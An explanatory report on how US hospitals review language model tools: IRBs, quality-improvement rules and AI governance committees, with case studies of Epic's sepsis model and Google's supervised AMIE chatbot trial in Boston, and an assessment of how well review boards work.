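# How hospitals review language model tools, and what this offers AI oversight

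## The reviews a hospital can apply to a language model tool

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write text in response to requests. Much of the work US hospitals give these models is clerical. Experts at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, wanted two tools first, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *A crash course in AI*. One records a visit and drafts the note for the medical record. The other compares a patient's message with the patient's history and drafts a reply for a clinician to edit. Peairs (2025), who co-chairs the AI oversight council at Johns Hopkins Medicine, reports both uses there in *AI and Governance*. Johns Hopkins also has a tool that sorts incoming messages by topic, one that summarizes patients' charts, and an exploratory model for hard medical questions, such as those about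 blood clots.

No single body reviews every language model tool. A hospital may send a tool to its purchasing and security staff, to an institutional review board (IRB, a committee that must approve most research on people before it starts), to a quality improvement office, to an AI governance committee, or to several of them. Federal device rules and accreditation standards sometimes add requirements. Which bodies review the tool depends on who proposes it, what they want to learn and what data it needs.

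The chart summarizer is a useful example. It reads a ward patient's record and drafts the "hospital course", the account of what happened between admission and discharge. A doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. The obvious danger is an unsupported claim, a statement that the record contradicts or does not contain. If the draft mentions an antibiotic that the patient never received and the doctor misses it, the next doctor may base treatment on that error.

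### Purchase and data

At UCI Health in California, every AI proposal starts with procurement. The vendor fills in a long questionnaire on data privacy, bias and how transparent the algorithm is, and IT staff, data scientists and AI researchers check the answers. The proposal then goes to the AI governance committee, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Who gets to say, ‘yes,’ to AI at UCI Health?* Johns Hopkins has three separate channels. A "software intake process" handles programs that connect to a clinical system or that the whole enterprise will use, the Data Trust governs patient data, and the AI council and its subcouncils judge the AI itself. A tool that summarizes patient charts would probably have to go through all three.

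Security reviewers decide only whether patient information may go into a piece of software. The University of Michigan Faculty Senate's *MAAC minutes* (2025) record that, as of December 2025, staff may use U-M GPT, the university's own chat service, with protected health information, the legal term for identifiable health data. That permission does not establish whether a summary written by U-M GPT is accurate enough to guide a patient's treatment.

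### When the project counts as research

Under the Common Rule (45 CFR 46), an IRB has to review the summarizer only if the project is research on human subjects. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person whom an investigator studies either by intervening or interacting with them to get information, or by obtaining, using or analyzing their identifiable private information, such as medical records.

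In its guidance on quality improvement, HHS turns these definitions into four questions, to be asked in order. Is the activity research? Does it involve human subjects? Does an exemption apply? If none does, does HHS conduct or support the work, or has the institution filed an assurance that brings the work under the rule? If the activity is not research, the rule does not apply. Most quality improvement projects, meaning work to improve care at one institution, are not research.

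Suppose the department of medicine wants its doctors to spend less time on discharge paperwork. It buys the summarizer and switches it on for every doctor on two wards. It times the paperwork before and after, has a nurse check a sample of summaries against the records, and uses the results to decide whether to renew the contract. Because the aim is local and the results inform a management decision, the hospital could reasonably call this quality improvement, and no IRB would see it.

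Suppose two researchers on the same wards win a federal grant to test whether machine-written summaries reduce readmissions. They randomly assign each patient a machine-written or doctor-written summary, hold back the results until the last patient has gone home, and plan to report an effect that other hospitals can rely on. This version is research with human subjects, so it goes to the IRB.

Both versions use the same software, which can make the same mistakes. The first version gives every patient on the two wards a machine-written summary and the second gives one to about half of them, but only the second goes before a board whose job is to protect patients. The Common Rule uses a project's purpose and design to determine whether it needs review. Risk is considered only afterwards, when a board decides how closely to review the project.

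Since anyone can declare a purpose, reviewers look for signs of it in the design. Stanford University's *Quality Assessment/Quality Improvement (QA/QI)* lists features that make research more likely:

- randomization of patients to compare interventions
- treatments beyond current science and experience
- key researchers with no lasting commitment to local care
- feedback that the team delays so as not to bias the results
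- money from an outside research organization

None of these alone settles whether a project is research. Stanford's example of a quality improvement study randomized patients to three ways of keeping up with their medication: a cell phone with reminder calls, reminder calls without the phone, or taking the pills while staff watched. A plan to publish does not settle the question either. HHS points out that people publish accounts of non-research work for many reasons, and that a project can be research even if nobody plans to publish it.

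Language model tools fit this scheme awkwardly. In each of HHS's examples of putting a practice in place without doing research, the practice already has a track record: a database shown to reduce radiation over-exposure, a procedure known to cut prescription errors, a widely accepted test of mental capacity. HHS's example on the research side is a project that introduces an "untested clinical intervention" partly to gather scientific evidence of how well it works. A newly bought summarizer has no track record at the hospital that buys it, and whether it is a clinical intervention depends on whether a discharge summary counts as treatment or paperwork. HHS wrote this guidance before the 2018 revision of the rule and describes it as non-binding, so each institution has to decide for itself.

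Institutions can classify the same work differently. A program to make Texas health centers tobacco-free had IRB approval from the University of Houston when its team moved to MD Anderson Cancer Center in 2022. MD Anderson judged the work to be quality improvement and sent it to a separate board. *Optimizing Tobacco-Free Workplace Programs* explains that this board is not an ethics committee in the way an IRB is.

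Denver Health, a safety-net hospital system in Colorado, set up a committee in 2018 to sort quality improvement projects from research. Hasnain‐Wynia, Everhart and colleagues (2025), in *From ethical guidance to practice*, report that the committee reviewed 379 submissions in seven years. It approved 78% (roughly 296) as quality improvement and referred 8% (about 30) to the Colorado Multiple Institutional Review Board. Another 13% needed clarification or were withdrawn. These figures cover quality improvement in general, not AI specifically, and exclude projects that staff never submitted, but they give a rough sense of how often such a committee refers a project to a review board. The hospital also benefits from having someone other than a project's sponsor decide how to classify it.

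Projects that do reach an IRB may get a fairly light review. If the research carries only minimal risk (no greater than that of daily life or a routine examination) and fits a listed category, the board's chair or one designated member can review it alone. The board can also waive consent when the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm patients' rights or welfare, and the study could not practicably be done without the waiver.

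The University of Washington uses a more explicit form of risk tiering, the practice of sorting tools by possible harm so that riskier ones get more review. Its IRB guidance of August 2025 divides AI studies into discovery, translation and deployment. In the first two stages, researchers develop and validate a system without letting it affect anyone's care, and a shortened review is usually enough. In deployment, the system may affect treatment, and the full board is more likely to review the study. The board reviews one stage at a time, so a team that tested a summarizer on old records would have to return for another review before any doctor in the study relied on it. HHS does not count the analysis of records as human subjects research if investigators cannot readily identify the patients, but the university now requires review of some such studies because AI may re-identify them.

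### The hospital's own AI committee

If the department's version of the summarizer project counts as quality improvement, the hospital still has to decide whether doctors may use the tool. In a hospital with an AI governance committee, that decision starts with the committee.

Michigan Medicine founded its Clinical Intelligence Committee in 2018, well before the current language models. Its *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* gives votes to nine units. Four are informatics (clinical computing) groups for physicians, nursing, pathology and radiology. The others are the chief medical office, the innovation office, ethics, information technology, and quality. Pharmacy and research representatives attend without a vote. Lawyers, compliance staff and the office of patient experience come as guests when the committee needs them, but patients have no seat of their own.

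The committee meets once a month for an hour and a half. Before it sees a proposal, the co-chairs meet the requester, check that the hospital does not already own a similar tool, find out whether an existing vendor sells one, and confirm that reliable data exist to test the proposed tool. At least six of the nine units must be present for a vote, and every voting member present must agree. The members look for a demonstrated need, an executive sponsor, a technical owner and good documentation, and check that the tool does not introduce bias. They then endorse or defer the tool.

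One objector can hold up a tool, but the duty to bring a tool to the committee is weaker. The charter says sponsors "should" seek endorsement before they ask for IT resources or put a tool into a workflow. In practice, the IT department enforces this by consulting the committee before it commits staff or money. That works well for a summarizer that has to run inside the medical record system, but it would work less well for a chat service that a doctor can open in a browser. The charter also ranks requests by their importance to the institution, from "institutional driver" down to "non-critical operations", but not by possible harm, so a tool that sorts messages and a tool that advises on blood clots would go through the same intake process.

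Johns Hopkins divides its reviews among a 21-member oversight council and three subcouncils, for clinical, imaging and operational tools. Each applicant answers six questions, beginning with what problem the tool is meant to solve and ending with what new risks it brings and how the applicant will reduce them. A subcouncil can advance a proposal, disapprove it or postpone a decision to get more information, and Peairs notes that it often asks for a pilot and a second review.

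"The review board approved it" therefore means something different from "the hospital approved it". Under the Common Rule, IRB approval means that research may go ahead within the board's conditions and "other institutional and federal requirements". It is a judgment about a study and the people in it, and the regulation limits which harms the board may weigh. A governance committee's endorsement is a judgment about a tool in routine use. Michigan separates the two on its forms. Since May 2026 its IRB application has included questions about how a study uses AI, and University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* instructs researchers to report any consultation with the Clinical Intelligence Committee as a separate item. The randomized version of the summarizer project could have IRB approval but no permission to keep running after the trial, while the department's version could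 run for years with the committee's endorsement and without IRB review.

### Why hospitals test on their own patients

A committee that asks how accurate a tool is will often get the vendor's figures. Hospitals learned to distrust such figures from their experience with an older kind of software. By 2021, most US hospitals and health systems used record software from Epic Systems. In 2018, Epic had released a model that estimated each inpatient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that kills quickly if doctors miss it. The model was a statistical formula that didn't use a language model, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on.

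Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. This is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine and found an area under the curve of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) and sent alerts on 18% of hospitalizations, according to a summary from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Alerts might have mattered most for patients whose sepsis the model caught and clinicians had missed, but they made up only 7% of all sepsis cases (also reported in Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis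 Model is lacking in predictive power*).

Epic had calculated its figure correctly, but it had built the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by flagging patients whose doctors are already treating them. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between the two results to these definitions in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A vendor's figure can be correct without measuring what the hospital needs to know. This is the best argument for local validation, which means testing a tool on the hospital's own patients, records and workflows before relying on it.

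Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It outperformed the old version at all four, with an area under the curve between 0.82 at Michigan and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Epic's own figures were 0.83 to 0.86. The alarm threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases varied widely, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, in Georgia, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's setting. Staff would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began in the next twelve hours.

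The IRB at each of the four sites approved this study's analysis of patients' records and waived consent. The hospitals, not the IRBs, had decided to let the model send alerts.

A language model is harder to test in this way. A computer can count how many of the patients flagged by the sepsis model go on to develop sepsis, but no later event shows whether a summary was right. Clinicians have to take a sample of their own patients, read each summary against the full record, and count the unsupported claims and important omissions. This takes much more staff time per case. The case for testing locally is probably just as strong as for the sepsis model, since hospitals differ in their note templates, abbreviations and how much old text their doctors copy forward.

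### From silent running to daily use

Old records are tidier than live ones, so some hospitals add a silent evaluation, in which they run the tool on current patients without showing its output to the staff who treat them. Under Michigan's charter, the committee decides whether a new model should run in the background, and after six months it decides whether the model is fit for clinical use. Peairs presents an AI lifecycle from the Coalition for Health AI, which writes guidelines for AI in medicine. In that lifecycle, silent evaluation comes after local validation and before a small pilot.

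A silent run tests a summarizer on half-finished notes and late test results at no risk to patients, but it cannot show what doctors will do with the drafts, because nobody sees them. It therefore doesn't test the main safeguard for most of these tools, the clinician check, which is the rule that a clinician reads and corrects the output before anyone uses it. Nor does it show how much that check is weakened by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Silent running is also hard to arrange once a hospital depends on a tool. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both sepsis models silently side by side, but the four health systems needed the alerts for patient care, so the new version went live and only the old one ran in the background.

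In a pilot, a small group of staff use the tool for real work, and the results can be disappointing. At Johns Hopkins, support staff made little use of the drafted replies to patients. Peairs's slides list the chart summarizer as "Tried & failed", followed by a new trial of Epic's next version. That account is too brief to be much help to another hospital considering the same product. The new trial also points to a problem with long evaluations, because what a hospital learns about one version may not hold for the next. Pilots are also limited to what their designers chose to measure. Michigan's pilot of note-writing software found a decrease in burnout among doctors, but that finding doesn't show whether the notes are accurate.

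Some hospitals monitor tools after launch. The Johns Hopkins council regularly reviews tools already in use, and the lifecycle it works from ends with audits to decide whether to keep, refine or retire each one. UCI Health watches for declining performance and runs its own second check even on algorithms built into the record system. The request workflow in Michigan's charter ends with the decision on clinical use and any request for money, and has no step for reviewing the tool again.

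Hospitals don't always stop using a tool when a study finds that it works badly. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and three years after Epic released a replacement for its sepsis model, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, and more than 100 organizations were still using the original. Some of those still using the original may have tested it and had good reason to keep it, since its performance varied widely in outside tests. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. But Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly put such tools into use without validating them, and a hospital that hasn't tested the model can't know where in that range its own results would fall.

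## Google's diagnostic chatbot at Beth Israel Deaconess, a trial approved by a review board

In 2025, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, took far more care with a language model tool than many hospitals had taken with Epic's sepsis model. After getting an IRB's approval, it invited patients to describe their symptoms to a Google chatbot before an urgent care visit, which here means a prompt appointment at the hospital's primary care clinic for a new complaint that isn't an emergency. A physician watched every chat until 100 patients had completed one.

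The chatbot, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), runs on Gemini, Google's family of language models. Up to five days before the visit, it asks the patient by text what is wrong and follows up on the answers. It ends with a list of possible diagnoses for the patient to raise with the clinician, who should then get a transcript and a summary. AMIE also drafted a plan of tests, treatment and follow-up for each patient. The researchers did not show these plans to patients or clinicians, but kept them for a later comparison.

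AMIE's messages went straight to patients, so clinicians could not check them first, as they usually do with a chart summarizer's drafts. The trial therefore needed other protections.

### From approval to debrief

The project clearly counted as research, since the investigators interacted with patients to learn something that would apply elsewhere. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), Google's own account of the trial, reports that an IRB approved it and that the team registered it in advance. Preregistration commits researchers to their outcome measures before they see the data. The main measures in this trial were the number and type of chats that supervisors cut short, the quality of the conversations, and the experience of patients and clinicians. The registry entry, as ClinicalTrialsFind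 reproduces it in *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting*, gives April 1, 2025 as the start date and classes the study as "observational", which is an odd label because the trial gave patients a chatbot they would not otherwise have used.

Staff invited patients as they booked their appointments and told them that refusing would not affect their care. Of the 140 eligible patients who agreed by phone, 20 never completed the written consent form online, and six completed it but missed the chat. The other 114 started the chat.

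According to the copy of the registry entry at Syfrah, patients needed English listed as a primary language in their record, and the trial excluded visits about pregnancy or a psychiatric concern, first visits to establish care, and follow-ups. The researchers also screened out people who needed emergency care and people without a laptop or desktop computer. Two patients still got through whose bookings gave a different reason from their real concern, which was pregnancy for one and mental health for the other. The team removed both from the study after their real concerns came out during the chat. Another 12 dropped out because of system failures, technical trouble on the patient's side or departures from the protocol.

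Before the full study, the team ran a pilot with ten patients, then paused recruiting as planned. Hospital staff read all the data, including the transcripts, to see whether the supervision was working. The team then resumed recruiting without changing the protocol.

The supervision itself ran over a video call. The patient shared a computer screen, and a physician watched the chat live with camera and microphone off. Seven physicians divided this work. Their training was to stop a chat if any of four criteria applied:

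- immediate concern about harm to the patient or to someone else
- significant emotional distress linked to the chatbot
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgment
- a request from the patient to end the session

The third criterion could cover almost any serious medical mistake. The team deliberately left it broad, so its effect depended on what each physician noticed and how much it worried them. After the chat, the supervisor held a safety debrief with the patient and could correct anything AMIE had got wrong. Hospital staff then removed identifying details from each transcript by hand, and a member of the study team checked the result before Google received it.

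### What the supervisors and raters found

No supervisor stopped a chat, but supervisors spoke up on three occasions, either during the chat or at the end. In the first case, a supervisor asked more about a patient's symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. In the second, a supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, a supervisor corrected AMIE, which had told a patient that a past operation was still to come.

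Those three remarks come from the team's write-up of March 2026. The Lancet has since published a peer-reviewed version, which Schaekermann (2026) announced in October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Accounts of that version describe more intervention by supervisors. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), they corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement. Yesil (2026), in *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits*, mentions minor hallucinations and "frequent" additions by supervisors but gives no count. The figures of three and six may differ because of what the team chose to count.

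Of the 100 patients, 98 went on to their appointments. Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases (90%), ranking it in the top three in 73 (about 75%) and first in 55 (56%). In eight of the 88, AMIE's suggestion was very close but not exact.

The diagnoses used to score AMIE were also less certain than they might seem. A test such as a scan or blood test confirmed the diagnosis in only 46 patients. For the other 52, the record held a clinician's judgment, and that clinician may have read AMIE's list before the visit. If the clinician accepted AMIE's first suggestion and the complaint cleared up by itself, AMIE would have been scored as correct whether or not the suggestion was right. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in this group, but the difference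 was not statistically significant, and complaints that clear up by themselves may be easier to diagnose.

Physicians rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans alongside those of the clinician who saw the patient, without knowing which was which. They judged the two lists of diagnoses equally good in 67 of 98 cases. They preferred the clinician's plan in 26 cases and AMIE's in 25. But the clinicians' plans scored significantly better on practicality and cost-effectiveness. They gave the top mark for practicality to 91 of the clinicians' plans and 73 of AMIE's.

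AMIE had no access to the patient's record and could not examine anyone, which probably explains much of that gap. Safety ratings did not differ significantly, though raters marked two of AMIE's plans, and none of the clinicians', as unfavorable on safety. A trial with 98 patients could easily miss a small but real difference in safety.

The trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether visits went better because of the chatbot. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam acknowledged in March that it supports no quantitative claims of benefit over ordinary care. In its October headline about better relationships between patients and physicians, Google claimed more than this design can support. The evidence for that claim comes from surveys and interviews, including interviews with the ten clinicians who saw the most trial patients. They reported that these patients arrived better prepared.

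### What zero stops in 100 chats can prove

Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes the Boston trial's goal as demonstrating the system's safety, measured partly by the number of supervisor interruptions. Even with zero interruptions, the best possible result on that measure, the system could still pose a fair amount of risk.

Suppose that every chat has the same probability $p$ of needing a stop, and that chats are independent of one another. The probability of seeing no stops in 100 chats is then $(1-p)^{100}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

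$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

So the trial is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or one stop in every 34 chats. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper bound at roughly $3/n$ after $n$ observations without an event.

A chatbot that needed stopping once in 100 chats would have a 37% chance of finishing this trial without a stop. One that needed stopping once in 1,000 chats would have a 90% chance, so its result would usually look the same as a perfect chatbot's. The hospital would have had to watch about 3,000 chats without a stop to lower the bound to one in 1,000. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period. If each had begun with a chat, supervisors would have stopped about 43 chats at the 3% rate.

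The true rate may well be far lower than 3%, and earlier studies of medical chatbots also found that supervisors rarely had to step in. The 3% figure is the lowest upper bound that 100 chats can establish on their own.

The bound also applies only to stops, not to mistakes or harm. AMIE's error about the operation did not count as a stop, and neither would a mistake that the supervisor missed. The corrections are a better measure of how often a physician had something to add. If supervisors stepped in during six chats out of 100, the 95% range for the underlying rate is about 2% to 13%.

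Two of the three remarks in the March write-up about supervisors stepping in concerned emergencies, which the trial had tried to exclude. The trial sent no patient to emergency care, so it did not test whether AMIE can recognize someone who needs it. Other chatbots have had trouble with this. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* cites a test in which Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases in 16 variations each and compared its advice with physicians' triage decisions. They found significant limitations in how it directed patients with acute problems. AMIE is a different system and may do better, but the Boston trial offers no evidence either way.

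### Who took part and who did the judging

The 100 patients who completed a chat amount to about 7% of the clinic's urgent care visits in those months. They were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, with 51% under 50, while people over 60 made more than half of all the visits. The computer requirement probably contributed to the age gap. Supervisors noted that older patients often needed longer chats because they typed slowly and had long medication lists and complicated histories.

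The patients' complaints also differed. Rare or complex diagnoses made up about 8% of the trial's cases, against roughly 20% of the clinic's urgent visits. Metabolic and endocrine problems, such as diabetes, made up 6% of the clinic's visits, but nobody in the trial had one. These numbers are small, but they suggest that AMIE was tested on somewhat easier cases than it would handle if the clinic offered it to everyone.

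Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study, and Google employees were among the authors. Adam Rodman, a Beth Israel Deaconess physician and the last-named author, was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study. Going by the initials in the write-up, he was also one of the two physicians who decided whether AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis. That task requires judgment, particularly when an answer is "very close, but not exact".

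As a precaution, the two physicians scored each case separately before discussing their disagreements, and no rater assessed the quality of a chat that he or she had supervised. The supervisors' decisions about whether to stop a chat are harder to check, because only one physician watched each chat live. The panel that later graded the transcripts found few serious faults, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody outside the project has repeated the grading.

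### A different model after 50 chats

Halfway through the trial, AMIE became slow to respond because the research servers were short of computing power. After 50 completed chats, the team replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the lighter, faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the delays went away. The team expected the switch to cause "only minimal" loss of performance.

The paper's account of the switch between models mentions no IRB review, new pilot or second safety pause. The board may still have reviewed the change, since researchers do not always write up routine amendments. Under the Common Rule, a board must have procedures to ensure that researchers follow the approved protocol until it has reviewed any proposed change. The rule makes an exception for changes that remove an immediate hazard to patients, but slow replies are not such a hazard. Whether the switch needed approval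 depends on how the protocol described AMIE. Either model would fit a protocol that specified only a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5, but if the protocol named Pro, the team should have gone back to the board.

However the switch was documented, it weakens the evidence. The ten-patient pilot and the pause that followed tested AMIE running on Pro, and the main results pool the two versions. Each version had about 50 chats, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of stops is close to 6% for either version alone. The team could have tested the forecast of "minimal expected degradation" by reporting corrections and diagnostic accuracy separately for each model.

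The patients were probably not in much more danger, because a physician was still watching every chat. Live supervision protects against a worse model as well as a bad reply. A hospital that had dropped supervision based on the first 50 chats would have been much more exposed.

AMIE has also changed since the trial. Palepu (2026), in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*, describes tests of a version that holds live video consultations in simulated settings. The Boston trial tested a text chatbot in 2025, so a hospital that acquires a later version would have to decide how much of that evidence still applies.

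### Which protections could survive routine use

Having a physician watch each chat would be the hardest safeguard to keep in routine use. The trial used one physician per patient for the whole conversation, an arrangement the team calls resource intensive. A clinic doing the same would use one doctor's time to save part of another's, and it would need enough supervisors to cover every chat at whatever hour patients started one.

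Less demanding versions exist. The health company Alan has a physician rate each reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. In simulations, Google has tried a form of AMIE that takes the history but gives its diagnoses and plan only to a physician, who reviews them later. This would restore something like the usual clinician check, but patients would not get an immediate answer, which may be what they want most. Cedars-Sinai, in Los Angeles, already starts its virtual urgent care visits with an AI interview. Patients answer an average of 25 questions in five minutes, and a physician then manages the visit.

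These arrangements all rely on a clinician reading the model's output, and in Boston that step was unreliable. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those they said they had no chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand. Whether clinicians read either one before the other 38 visits is unknown. Research staff had to email the transcripts because AMIE was not connected to the medical record. The team expects a direct connection to make delivery more efficient, but it would not give busy clinicians more time to read.

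Of the 44 visits where clinicians did have the chance, they rated the material helpful in 33. In 25, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. This influence is valuable when AMIE is right, but it would cause harm through automation bias when AMIE is wrong. Supervisors warned that a doctor might settle too early on a diagnosis the chatbot suggested.

The exclusions would also be hard to enforce. Two of the 114 patients who started a chat had a concern that the trial meant to exclude, even though staff had checked their records and spoken to them by phone. A clinic that sent the chatbot's link to everyone who booked could screen patients only by their stated reason for the visit, which would sometimes be wrong. Patients in the trial also knew that a physician could see their screen. Without an observer, more patients might argue with the chatbot or paste in claims from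 the internet, which can make a language model's answers less safe.

Other protections would be much easier to provide. A hospital could keep the right to end a chat at any time, tell patients plainly what the tool is, and name the exact model version in its approval. The planned pause would transfer particularly well. After each change of model, staff could read the first ten transcripts before letting the tool continue. Doing that after chat 50 in Boston would have delayed the trial slightly and answered the most obvious question about Flash.

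Google has since launched a larger trial, a nationwide randomized study of AI in virtual care with Included Health, a US health care provider. Google had announced the study by early February 2026, about a month before it published the Boston results. *Google Study To Examine Conversational AI's Impact on Virtual Care Workflows* (Gamble, 2026) also covered the announcement. Random assignment will provide the comparison group that the Boston trial lacked, and a national study can recruit far more people. Google Research's *SymptomAI*, a separate randomized study of symptom interviews outside the clinic, enrolled 13,917 participants and gave each of them one of five experimental chatbots. If a study of that size split its participants evenly and one chatbot had no serious events, the upper bound on that chatbot's rate of serious events would be about 0.1%.

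However large the new trial is, what it shows will also depend on how physicians supervise the chats. If they watch live, the trial will again measure how safe the chatbot is while a doctor is watching. Reviewing the chats afterwards would be much closer to what a hospital could afford to run every day.

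## What research review boards may consider, and how well they work

An IRB that reviews a trial such as AMIE's in Boston works from a fixed list of criteria, section 46.111 of the Common Rule. It may approve a study only if the study meets all of them. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), they come to roughly this:

- The design keeps risks to subjects low, where possible by relying on procedures the patients would undergo anyway.
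- The remaining risks are reasonable in relation to any benefit to the subjects and to the importance of the knowledge the study may produce.
- The researchers choose subjects fairly.
- They obtain and document informed consent, unless the board waives it.
- They protect privacy and, where appropriate, monitor the data for signs of harm.
- Subjects who are vulnerable to pressure, such as children and prisoners, get extra safeguards.

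Most of a board's hard judgments involve comparing risks with benefits, and the rule limits what it may count as a risk. If patients would receive the same drug outside the study, the board leaves its side effects out of the comparison. Under the rule, as reproduced in East Carolina University's *Criteria for IRB Approval*, the board also "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The rule gives effects on public policy as an example. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the same clause in its rule for studies of drugs and devices.

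### What the clause on long-range effects leaves out

In the randomized trial of the chart summarizer, the board can consider the risk that a trial patient gets the wrong treatment because of an unsupported claim, and the risk that patients' records leak. It should not consider harm that would come from applying the trial's result, even if that harm could reach far more patients than took part in the trial. For example, if the trial succeeds, a hundred hospitals might buy the tool because of it. Some might then give doctors less time to check discharge papers, and junior doctors might lose practice in working out what mattered during a patient's stay.

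The clause also makes the comparison lopsided. Boards count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favor, and much of that importance lies in how people will later use it, but boards don't count the damage that later use may do.

There is still a good case for the clause. An IRB needs only five members, including at least one nonscientist and one person from outside the institution, and these requirements don't make it good at forecasting the effects of a technology. Members who disliked a study's likely conclusions could block it by predicting that bad policy would follow. The clause also restricts only the board. Under section 46.112, officials of the institution can consider a study's wider effects and turn it down after the IRB has approved it, but they cannot allow a study that the IRB has rejected.

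### How AI studies end up with light review or none

Many AI studies never have to meet the full list of criteria. Suppose a team wants to build a model from 200,000 old discharge records. If the team cannot readily identify the patients, the Common Rule requires no review. If it keeps names and dates, the study may still be exempt, because section 46.104 exempts some analysis of identifiable health information that federal privacy rules already cover. When the team later tries a prototype with a few doctors, the IRB may find the risk minimal and leave the review to one member. The full board might not discuss the model until a trial in which it could plausibly hurt someone.

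Another exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions", which must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to offend or embarrass anyone. A ten-minute conversation with a chatbot could qualify if the subjects are adults who agree to it beforehand. Researchers may mislead the subjects only if the subjects have also agreed to be misled.

Research on public posts can also escape review, since the rule exempts analysis of publicly available identifiable information. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of studies using data from the discussion site Reddit mentioned a review board or used a similar term. Some of the other studies may have been reviewed or formally exempted without reporting it.

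Light review makes sense for most of this work. A full board would add little to a plan for counting abbreviations in anonymous notes. The lighter routes' weakness is that they depend on early judgments about whether patients can be identified and how risky the study is. AI might re-identify patients, which complicates the first judgment. A study of a new tool is partly meant to find out how risky the tool is, so a finding of minimal risk may rest on little evidence.

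### What studies of the boards have measured

Researchers know more about how IRBs work than about whether they protect research participants, and the evidence on how they work is mostly unfavorable. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, a 2011 review, found that boards given identical protocols sometimes asked for different and even conflicting revisions, and that some of their decisions conflicted with federal guidance. There was enough evidence to show that IRBs impose a burden, but not enough to estimate its size. The problem was clearest in studies at several sites, where each local board reviewed the same study. Since January 2020, most federally funded studies involving more than one US institution have had to use a single IRB. This prevents boards from making conflicting demands, but it doesn't show which boards' demands were right.

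Lidz and colleagues documented what 20 IRB panels at ten large medical institutions discussed in 104 reviews, according to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. Half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits, although that comparison is one of the criteria for approval. For studies with more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address ways to reduce it. A reviewer may have settled some of these points before the meeting, so the lack of discussion doesn't prove that they were neglected, but the other members had no chance to disagree.

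These findings support two criticisms of IRBs. Some critics think IRBs overreach by delaying harmless studies, fussing over wording and redesigning research that investigators understand better than the boards do. Lidz and colleagues found that panels often asked for changes to the research design, which many people consider outside an IRB's job. Other critics think IRBs miss too much. Both criticisms can be true of the same board, since it may spend most of a meeting on a consent form and never ask whether the study's risks are worth taking.

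IRB overreach also discourages good studies of hospital AI. When review is slower and less predictable, a department is more tempted to skip the randomized trial of its summarizer and call the rollout quality improvement. Patients would then lose the protection of an IRB and the benefit of a good study.

There is much less evidence on how well review by institutional review boards (IRBs) protects people. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. Its report *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that the two agencies overseeing about 2,300 IRBs in the United States, the FDA and HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), had not assessed this protection, though an inspector general had urged work on ways to measure it as early as 1998.

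The agencies check whether boards follow the rules, but not often. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year from fiscal 2010 through 2021, and OHRP averaged seven. More than 1,600 organizations ran boards that reviewed HHS-supported research, so at that pace OHRP would need over 200 years to visit each organization once. Its compliance division had three or four staff members. OHRP chose which boards to inspect partly by how many studies they reported reviewing, but it did not verify those numbers. One organization with eight boards had reported the combined total for all eight as the number for each board.

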